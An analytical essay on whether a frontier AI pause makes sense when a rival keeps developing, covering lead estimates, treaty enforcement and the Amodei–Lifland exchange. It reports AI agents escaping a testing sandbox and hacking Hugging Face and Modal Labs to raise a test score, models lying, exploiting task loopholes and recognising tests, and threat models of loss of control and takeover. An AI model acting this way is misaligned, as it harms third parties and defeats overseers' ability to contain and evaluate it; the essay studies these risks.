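# Does it matter who leads? Relative lead and absolute capability in judging an AI pause with holdouts

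## What a pause with a holdout is, and how a lead is measured

An AI pause is a halt to work that makes the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier AI, more capable. Existing systems stay in use, and safety research continues. Most proposals call for the United States and China to stop together. The case is harder when the leading country stops and a rival keeps going.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the American nonprofit AI Futures Project, estimates that if the United States halted, China would take about a year to catch up. The end of that year could bring a disaster, or the United States could lose something valuable, such as military security or influence over how the world uses AI. It is also possible that neither would happen and the two countries would simply have equally good AI.

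The *leader* is the country that is ahead in AI and pauses its development, and a *holdout* is a country that keeps developing it. The *danger threshold* is the level of capability at which an AI system could cause an irreversible global catastrophe if its makers lost control of it. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against their makers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. *First arrival* is the date when the first country crosses the danger threshold.

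Nobody knows where the threshold is, and assuming a single threshold is a simplification. AI Futures Project thinks in terms of risk per month of development, with later months probably more dangerous than early ones.

### Raw lead and catch-up time

There are two common ways to state a lead in months. The *raw lead* is how many months ago the leader first reached the capability the holdout has now. It concerns the past, so an analyst can estimate it from test scores and dates. The *catch-up time* is how many months the holdout needs to reach the capability at which the leader stopped. It is a forecast that depends on what the holdout can do without a leader to follow.

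A leader's raw lead can differ a good deal from the time a holdout would need to catch up after the leader stops. AI Futures Project put the American raw lead at about four to eight months, but gave China a year to catch up. The figures differ because much of China's progress comes from algorithms that Americans discovered and from *distillation*, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A leader that has stopped produces no newer models to distil and fewer discoveries to copy, though the holdout can go on distilling the leader's existing models while they remain in use. *The scramble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts China six months behind the American frontier, but guesses that it would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States stopped.

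By contrast, a state that steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can draw level almost at once, however large the raw lead was. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" for as long as China could take most of it overnight. AI Futures Project also judges American companies to be far from secure against other states. An estimate of how long catching up would take therefore includes an assumption about security, which is often unquantified.

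Both measures also assume that capability runs along one scale. AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It also wants auditors to see results for models that companies keep in-house, since comparing only public models could misstate the gap. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that one scale is enough, because a country leads on particular capabilities, by some amount and for some time, and a small edge in model quality does not yet amount to military domination.

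Parrack also distinguishes a lead of a few months in research from a lead of several years in *compute* (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI), and puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. A holdout could therefore build a model as good as the leader's best but run far fewer copies of it.

### Drawing level and crossing the threshold

Suppose the raw lead is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12. Suppose also that the leader, had it carried on, would have crossed the danger threshold 10 months after the date on which it stopped, and that the holdout, once level, needs another 14. The numbers are invented, but they give a timeline:

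| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| −6 | The leader has the capability that the holdout will have at month 0 |
| 0 | The leader pauses; the holdout continues |
| 10 | The leader would have crossed the danger threshold without a pause |
| 12 | The holdout draws level with the point where the leader stopped |
| 26 | The holdout crosses the danger threshold: first arrival |

The holdout draws level in month 12, and nobody crosses the threshold until month 26. Crossing it need not cause a disaster, because the threshold is defined by what a system could do if its makers lost control, and they might keep control. The gap between the two dates depends on how far below the threshold the leader stopped. If it stopped just short, the holdout would draw level and cross within weeks, and the catch-up time would be close to a forecast of when the threshold is first crossed.

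If the leader instead resumes at its old speed in month 12, as soon as the holdout has drawn level, it still has 10 months of work to do. It therefore crosses in month 22, ahead of the holdout. The pause delays the first arrival by 12 months, from month 10 to month 22, exactly as long as the holdout took to catch up. AI Futures Project reasons this way when it says that slowing down at home can gain "at most a year or so", because it expects the United States to speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. Without that expectation, the delay could be longer than a year, and in the example it would be 16 months.

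Other estimates of a year in the same debate measure something different. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies use no more than 15% of their compute for research that makes AI more capable. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. This estimate measures the delay to an event on the way to dangerous AI, and its definition does not involve China's position.

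The length of a stop is also different from the delay it causes in dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model in which a company postpones a pretraining run, the long first stage of training, by six weeks while its other research continues. The median delay in dangerous capabilities is only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates it.

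### Pausing, pacing and who else stops

*Pacing* means slowing frontier AI development below its full speed without halting it, for example by going six weeks without a pretraining run. People use the word inconsistently. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, does not count a halt to training as pacing, while AI Futures Project counts a temporary halt as its first and simplest form. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means".

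A pause is easier to define, though not perfectly. According to AI Futures Project, one way to enforce it is to make companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, which leaves none for training. Engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and companies might stockpile training data to use afterwards. The leader's capability would then rise slightly during the pause or jump when it ends.

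People also confuse three proposals that differ in who stops and on what terms.

In a unilateral pause, one country pauses regardless of what the others do. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had this kind of pause in mind on 8 September 2026 when he said, according to the think tank Center for American Progress, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

A mutual pause binds several countries, but some states may still refuse to join. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, propose such an agreement, with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would halt dangerous advances and keep current, safe applications available. If both countries joined, the holdout would be a third state or a signatory that cheats, and estimates of China's catch-up time would be of little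 use in judging that holdout. In this case, AI Futures Project worries about "dark compute", chips outside the agreement's monitoring.

A conditional pause ends if others do not follow. Lifland, who works at AI Futures Project, wants such a pause, in which AI research and development stops as soon as possible and the leader then tries very hard to reach a deal with China. If the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race regardless, the work would resume as slowly as possible "without losing to China". While the leader waits for an answer, this kind of pause looks the same from outside as a unilateral one, although the two differ afterwards.

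The condition can also come before anyone stops, with each party waiting for the others' agreement so that none stops alone. David Krueger, who has spoken at protests for a pause, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world.

Most people who campaign for a pause want a mutual one. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a mock debate by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps proposing a transparent, enforceable agreement with China and says that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause". The opponent keeps answering as if America would stop alone while China raced ahead. Alexander cites Krueger's sequence and the campaign group PauseAI, which asks primarily for a treaty that China signs too. He also quotes a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known advocate of a halt, who writes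 that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind.

That seems a fair description of the campaigners, but the other side could still hold out. A government that proposes a mutual pause has to decide what it will do if that happens, and a government that follows Lifland's advice will have stopped before it knows whether the other side will agree.

### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

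The modern argument about pausing began with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to "include all key actors", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. The letter contains no plan for a country that refuses. The pause did not happen. Amodei has since written that pausing made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

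On 9 July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls for a "verified slowdown" by both countries, as Axios' *First look* reported, so neither is a holdout if the plan works.

Twelve days later, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. The agents had then hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

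On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that every company and country was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. About a week later, the AI Futures Project published its estimate of a year in a passage on whether slowing down at home would let China win.

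Amodei (2026) took up the employees' phrase in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons for a change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents would do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet. The essay proposes placing outside evaluators in each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

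In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei prefers measures such as a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before companies may use a much stronger model to improve its successors.

Lifland replied the next day, proposing to pause now and negotiate. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could cover, and so will probably require a deal with China. Amodei appears to think a slowdown in the US alone could achieve most of that reduction in risk. Like Amodei, Lifland would resume development rather than lose to China, so they are closer on this point than the exchange suggests.

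### The relative view and the absolute view

The *relative view* holds that a pause is worth much less, or does harm, if it causes the leader to lose its lead. Anthropic has stated the premise behind this view: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment."

On the *absolute view*, the value of a pause depends on how it changes when and how safely someone first reaches advanced AI, regardless of who it is. A holdout catching up is therefore not a loss in itself.

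## The case that the danger is the same whoever builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) state the absolute view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence would lead to human extinction if its makers used anything like current techniques and had "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". These conditions concern the makers' methods and knowledge, not their nationality, so by their argument an American system and a Chinese one would be equally deadly.

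Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start from this thesis and ask what governments should do if it is true, or if the chance of extinction is only 10%. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so anything that meets the definition is at or above the danger threshold.

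Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can yet reliably control an AI system above the danger threshold.
2. Every builder lacks the same knowledge of how to do it.
3. An uncontrolled system above the threshold harms its maker as well as its maker's rivals.
4. Therefore the first country to get there has not won anything.

### How well the premises hold

The evidence that nobody can control such a system comes mostly from weaker ones. Scher and colleagues explain that a model's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers set by an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read from these numbers why the model made a choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Users can still trick models into producing what their developers forbid, and models lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite efforts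 to stop them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face as a case of AI knowingly breaking rules to earn a reward. They also note that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

All this is good evidence that developers lack control now, but weaker evidence that they will still lack it later. Experts disagree about that. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, from AI that outperforms people at everything. So it seems fair to say that nobody has shown they can control such a system, though someone may still learn how.

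The argument depends most on the claim that every builder is equally ignorant. Without that claim, it shows that advanced AI is dangerous but not that it is equally dangerous whoever builds it. One reason to believe the claim is that all the leading builders train their models in broadly the same way and have the same difficulty understanding what happens inside those models. Scher and colleagues say that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to *align* an advanced system, meaning to make it reliably pursue what people want.

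But one builder can come to know more than another about how to align the system. A company might discover a method and keep it secret, and Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would encourage secrecy. Builders may also differ in how carefully they use what they know. Safety research continues during a pause, so the leader could come out of the pause knowing something the holdout does not. Anyone who holds the absolute view then has a strong reason to want the leader to share that knowledge. Rendall and colleagues favour joint safety research because it raises the chance that whoever builds the system first knows how to align it.

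The premise about shared harm is close to true by definition, since a global catastrophe also harms the country that caused it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls loss of control a "public cost", one that falls on both the developer and its rival. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the same group (the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven), contrasts this risk with the atomic bomb. The bomb's makers understood how it worked, and a bomb that worked as designed endangered only its target. A superintelligence could work as well as its designers hoped and still turn against them.

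A government could accept all of this and race anyway, if it thinks defeat is just as bad as extinction. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States puts its own chance of losing control at 10%. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate everyone else. A government that considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But if the whole 20% were Chinese domination, the United States should hold back if it judged extinction more than twice as bad. The physicist Arthur Compton judged extinction far worse than defeat. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, he said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

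So the conclusion that nobody wins also depends on judging extinction to be much worse than defeat. Most people would probably agree with that judgement, but it does not follow from the physical facts.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against a race to superintelligence by working out what follows from the beliefs that would justify it. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

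Racing makes sense, they say, only on two assumptions. One is that the winner gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly. The other is that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival, since a state that did not understand this advantage would have no reason to race for it. To provide the advantage, AI would have to improve in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. It would also have to neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons, because a country that can still retaliate cannot be dominated.

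Suppose these assumptions hold and the United States races. China and Russia can then see that they are about to lose their nuclear deterrent. They have a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out:

- The rivals might not have understood what superintelligence means, but then there would be nobody to race against.
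- The United States might keep the project secret, but its buildings, power use and supply chains would probably give it away.
- China might expect to win and so see no need to attack, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

If China can steal American AI work, the United States gains no lead, and if it can't, China will be more tempted to attack.

Even if the United States avoids a war, it still has to keep control of what it has built. A system that could overpower every other army could overpower its maker's too. The sudden leap in capability also makes losing control more likely, because methods that worked on one system may fail on a much stronger one soon afterwards. A race adds to the risk by drawing people away from safety research.

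Finally, if people do keep control of the system, the few who command it will have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely to succeed. A fast, secret project could end the liberal democracy its supporters wanted to defend.

This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both assumptions, but some people who want to stay ahead don't hold both. A government may just want better weapons or a larger market share. Katzke and Futerman accept that it can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

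They conclude that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They therefore say that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

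The same payoffs count against pausing alone. If its rival is certain to race, a state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Katzke and Futerman treat falling behind as a serious loss in its own right, which the absolute view does not. Their argument therefore supports a mutual pause but gives a leader little reason to pause when its rival has already refused.

### What to do about a holdout

If a holdout's superintelligence would be as deadly as the leader's, the holdout has to stop too. Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single superintelligence built outside their agreement to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. A treaty on superintelligence would have to prevent every such project. Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty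 probably limited the number of nuclear states but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

Scher and colleagues' draft offers three ways to deal with a country that stays out. The mildest is to make joining attractive by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They expect that the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other state, using economic sanctions where persuasion fails.

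The coalition would also deny compute to outsiders. Only members could own AI chips or chip factories that might lead to superintelligence, and only under supervision. Among members, no new training run could use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

Denying holdouts compute slows them but probably cannot work forever. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and the agreement does not require monitoring of runs that small. They would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, but that ban would not bind a holdout.

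As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is building superintelligence or is about to. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Outside emergencies, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could not use an attack to take territory or change a regime, and they would have to state publicly what would make them stop. Only members promise not to retaliate. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and members could still attack it afterwards.

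Katzke and Futerman doubt that much enforcement would be necessary, because leaders who understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want the threat of enforcement in writing for leaders who wrongly think superintelligence would benefit them. A holdout is more likely to have leaders of the second kind, since it has heard the case for stopping and refused.

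The bigger difficulty is that the plan depends on both the United States and China joining. They are the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and each has a veto. If China were the holdout, the coalition would lose half its leadership and would have to threaten a country that has nuclear weapons and its own chip industry.

Scher and colleagues also admit that the agreement might fail. They imagine leaders weighing the risk of a secret project abroad against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If the danger were the same whoever built it, leaders would have little to weigh. They would have a reason to build it only if they thought their own country was more likely to control it, or would do less harm with it.

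### Whether the leader should stop alone

People who broadly share this view of the danger disagree about whether the leader should stop alone. Scher and colleagues are unenthusiastic about it, writing in November 2025 that an American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They cite a comparison of models from different countries, so the figure looks more like the size of the American lead than the time a Chinese company would need to close it. They add that even a deal between the United States and China would last only a couple of years without global enforcement, because someone else would catch up. It is unclear how much longer the Chinese company in the first case, or whoever caught up in the second, would then need to reach superintelligence.

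In an earlier MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) see more use in the United States halting first. They do not expect an American halt to last, but think it could allow time to negotiate. It would also signal that the government takes the danger seriously, since it would be unlikely to halt otherwise. If the American lead is small or has vanished, they say, China would have to be part of the pause from the start. They also care about the size of the lead, then, but because a larger lead leaves more time to reach an agreement.

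PauseAI wants a treaty above all, but it has also said on its website that individual countries can and should act now. These positions are compatible if a national pause makes a treaty more likely, but they conflict if the other side just uses the time to catch up.

On a strict absolute view, it is hard to see how a pause could do harm by changing who arrives first. If the United States pauses and China arrives first, but a few months later than the United States would have, everyone has gained a few months. Supporters of this view who object to a pause would have to argue that a few months is too short to solve alignment, or that a failed pause would use up the public's willingness to try again. If they worry that the "wrong" country will arrive first, they have partly adopted the relative view.

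Roussel and colleagues have worked out when pausing alone would be in a country's own interest. In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs both countries C. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing has none. The leader should pause even though its rival is racing if

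C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × p − 1

Here p is the leader's chance of losing if both countries make the same choice, and B measures how much speed a country gains by racing. A leader well ahead has a small p, so it can justify pausing at a lower C.

With W = 1 and B = 1.5, as in one of Roussel and colleagues' cases, a leader with a 90% chance of winning should pause alone once the loss from a catastrophe would be about as large as the value of a safe win. The laggard would keep racing against a paused leader until the loss reached about 3.7 times that. Between the two values, it is rational for the leader to pause and for the laggard to keep racing, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". This happens even though both countries consider a catastrophe equally bad, because the laggard has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners.

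The result gives only limited support to stopping alone, because a "pause" in the model is closer to very careful pacing than to a halt. With these numbers, the paused leader still has a two-in-three chance of building superintelligence first, and it does so with no risk. The model also assumes that enough care guarantees control, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny for anything like today's methods.

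### If control is possible

If control is difficult but a careful builder can achieve it, the danger depends on how much time and effort each builder spends on safety, as well as on what builders don't know. AI companies such as Anthropic hope to use early AI systems to do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that systems weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may not be trustworthy. They call relying on this plan "an irresponsible gamble". That may be right, but the plan could still be more likely to work for some builders than for others.

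Their fallback figure of a 10% chance of extinction creates a similar problem. At 10%, humanity survives nine times out of ten, and in many of those cases somebody controls an extremely powerful technology. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that an aligned superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. They are right that no government would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a nuclear power station, and this is a good reason to try to stop everyone. But if that fails, it still matters who holds that power.

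The argument also applies less to deliberate misuse. A government that uses a controlled system to crush its opponents or conquer its neighbours does not suffer the harm it causes, so the premise about shared harm does not apply. Barnett and Scher rate an international halt as a low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and a medium risk for locking in a bad regime. They rate an American national project to build superintelligence as a high risk on everything except misuse. These ratings give a reason to prefer a halt to a race, but the paper has no matching rating for a Chinese project, so a leader cannot use them to judge how much worse, if at all, it would be for China to build superintelligence first.

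Katzke and Futerman reply that power over superintelligence would be dangerous in any government's hands, including America's. They agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, provided the United States stayed liberal and democratic, but they doubt it would after winning a race to superintelligence.

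## The case that it matters who leads

US officials have mostly spoken of falling behind China as a disaster in its own right. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it America's biggest risk on AI, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In September Bessent added that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). A week later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relayed that remark from Reuters. President Trump had by then shown no interest in having the government back a slowdown, according to Leicht and Singer (2026),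 in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

Bessent's wording covers less than it seems to. A China that has drawn level has not pulled away, and a leader that resumes work at that moment may never fall behind at all. To count against a pause, the relative view needs a reason why the leader's place matters. Its holders give four:

- **Slack:** a country well ahead can afford to be careful when care matters most.
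- **Norms and coercion:** the leading country shapes the rules for AI, and an authoritarian leader could use AI to repress its citizens or coerce other states.
- **Deterrence:** rivals are less likely to attack a country that is ahead.
- **Bargaining:** a country that is ahead gets better terms in negotiations.

People usually give these reasons together, but some require the leader to be first across the danger threshold, while others require only that it be ahead before anyone crosses it.

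### The lead Anthropic wants

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, describes what a lead would be for. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It thinks the United States and its allies could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed two channels through which Chinese companies keep up: American chips, which the companies smuggle in or use remotely in foreign data centres, and distillation of American models.

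The plan relies on compute. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and the advantage compounds as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Anthropic would use the extra months to set rules for advanced AI, repair weaknesses in computer systems before China could exploit them, deter aggression, and press Beijing to cooperate on AI governance and trade. It does not list slowing down among these uses. In the good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028.

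In the bad scenario, America still leads. Chinese models are slightly worse and a few months behind, but Chinese industry and the army adopt them faster, Chinese companies sell them cheaply abroad, and Chinese state hackers use them well. So Anthropic is partly worried that America's lead will be too small to be useful, and a pause could easily shrink it that far.

### What each reason requires

A country with slack can stop to test a system, or rebuild one that has gone wrong, without being overtaken. Anthropic argues that when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers take fewer precautions than American ones, but slack would be useful even if everyone were equally careful. The leader needs that slack just before the danger threshold. Normally it must also cross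 the threshold first, because its tests do not make the holdout's system any safer if the holdout crosses while the leader is still testing.

Setting norms takes much less. The leader only has to be ahead while other countries are choosing whose systems to use and whose rules to follow, and nobody has to cross the threshold. The leader may not need the best model. Anthropic describes four fronts in the competition: model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability. It acknowledges that China could make up for weaker models through faster adoption and cheap exports.

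Repression inside China is a weak reason to oppose a pause. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to do the watching and arresting, and Anthropic fears that AI will remove this limit. But a government that wants to watch its citizens only needs a system good enough for the job, and it makes little difference whether another country has a better one. An American lead protects people in China only if it delays when their government gets such a system. An American pause might delay that too, since Chinese companies would have less to copy.

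Coercion of other countries is a better reason to care who leads, because there the two sides' systems are used against each other. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Instead, the developers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. To keep this kind of advantage, a country must be the first to develop each dangerous capability, including many well below the danger threshold.

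Prasad and Welch make the argument about deterrence in *AI Race*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk in response to the 2023 open letter. They distinguish two kinds of race. A marathon is "definite" because it has a finish line, positions along the way hardly matter, and the result is permanent. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War was "indefinite". It had no finish line, each side could recover from a setback, and each feared being weaker at any moment. Prasad and Welch consider the AI race indefinite, and Anthropic likewise denies that there is a finish line.

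They argue that if China drew level for a while and expected to fall behind again, its leaders might decide to move against Taiwan while they could. They call this now-or-never pressure "temporal claustrophobia". If they are right, the leader does not have to cross the threshold, but it must never lose its lead, even briefly. A pause that ends as soon as the holdout draws level would create the kind of temporary parity they fear.

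A growing lead can create the same pressure. One of Prasad and Welch's own examples is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 partly because it expected its dependence on the Americans to keep growing. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by the research group FP Analytics, which warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Prasad and Welch also make an exception if safety concerns about human survival become "overwhelming", so their case assumes the danger is not yet that great.

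For bargaining, the leader has to be ahead during the talks, but it doesn't have to cross the threshold first, and a deal might aim to stop anyone from crossing it. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best while America has a large advantage. If so, a pause would weaken America's bargaining position a little more each month. But a lead wins concessions only if the leader is willing to give something in return, and America doesn't trade away any of its lead in either of Anthropic's scenarios. Lifland, by contrast, thinks pausing first would show China that America is serious.

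In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, Beall separates the competition with China for economic and military supremacy from the race to superintelligence, and wants America to win the first without causing a disaster in the second. Among the reasons for caring who leads, norms, deterrence and bargaining mostly concern the competition with China. Slack is the one that bears directly on loss of control, so people who hold the absolute view have more cause to take it seriously than the others.

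### Saving the pause until later

Some supporters of an international treaty use slack to argue against pausing alone now. A government could stop its companies if it believed they were about to build something that could overthrow it, but with a rival close behind, it would need to be far more certain of the danger first. A pause today narrows the lead over the rival, which makes it harder to pause later, when a pause would be more useful because the systems would be closer to the dangerous ones.

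In the invented timeline used earlier, the holdout needs 12 months to catch up after the leader stops, and the leader is 10 months' work from the danger threshold. Suppose the leader can either pause now or carry on for 10 months and pause just short of the threshold, and that the holdout would still need 12 months to catch up after the later pause.

| | Pause in month 0 | Pause in month 10 |
|---|---|---|
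| Holdout draws level | Month 12 | Month 22 |
| First arrival | Month 22 | Month 22 |
| Newest models to study during the pause | Today's | Models just short of the threshold |

The pause delays the first arrival by 12 months in both cases. If the leader waits before pausing, its researchers spend those months on models much like the dangerous ones. If it pauses at once, a rival has caught up by the time it goes back to work in month 12, and it will find it hard to stop again when the danger is greatest.

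People who argue this way compare an early pause with disarmament. One can favour treaties that shrink nuclear arsenals and still oppose NATO destroying all its weapons at once, which would expose it to Russian and Chinese blackmail without ending the danger of nuclear war. A small cut made in good faith would still leave a deterrent. They think giving up a lead in AI would be a much greater sacrifice than such a cut. They also warn campaigners that an early pause might make a treaty only slightly more likely and leave everyone worse off if none follows.

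Others doubt that a pause by one country would necessarily make the race closer. The holdout might pull so far ahead that it had more slack than anyone had before. It might feel less rushed and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in the leader's chips. These skeptics suggest asking how good it would be if China credibly stopped alone, and then how many of the same benefits an American pause would bring.

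Those who would save the pause think it unlikely that a holdout would stop too, or gain a commanding lead and use it to be careful. They agree that a holdout with nobody to copy would go more slowly, but they expect it to close the gap anyway, with most of the slowing coming early, when it helps least. The AI Futures Project's estimate that China would take about a year to make up four to eight months fits this view.

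The case for waiting also has a weakness, because nobody knows where the threshold is. A leader that means to stop just short of it may go past. Some campaigners think AI is already too dangerous and would stop first and sort out the technical details afterwards, so in their view month 10 may be too late.

### Why Amodei would slow down but not stop

Amodei wants to start slowing now, but only as far as the lead over Chinese projects allows. According to Bauschard, the first essay argues that if companies in democracies slowed by more than that lead, China could pull ahead. Qi reported that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow.

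This helps to explain why Amodei called for both a slowdown and tighter restrictions on China in the same essay. Slowing China gives America more room to slow down itself. He urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported these requests along with the Chinese commerce ministry's charge that they proved an American bid for hegemony.

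Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, if researchers used it for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He opposes a pause for reasons besides China. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also believes people can build AI safely.

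Much of the argument depends on that last belief. In the second essay, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If care makes that much difference, it matters a great deal whether the careful developers are ahead.

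Amodei writes of Anthropic's belief that AI can be built safely, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." This condition does not mention China or specify what evidence would be enough. Taken literally, it would have Anthropic stop even if Chinese companies carried on. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei expected both countries to keep developing AI "absent very strong evidence of danger", and called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

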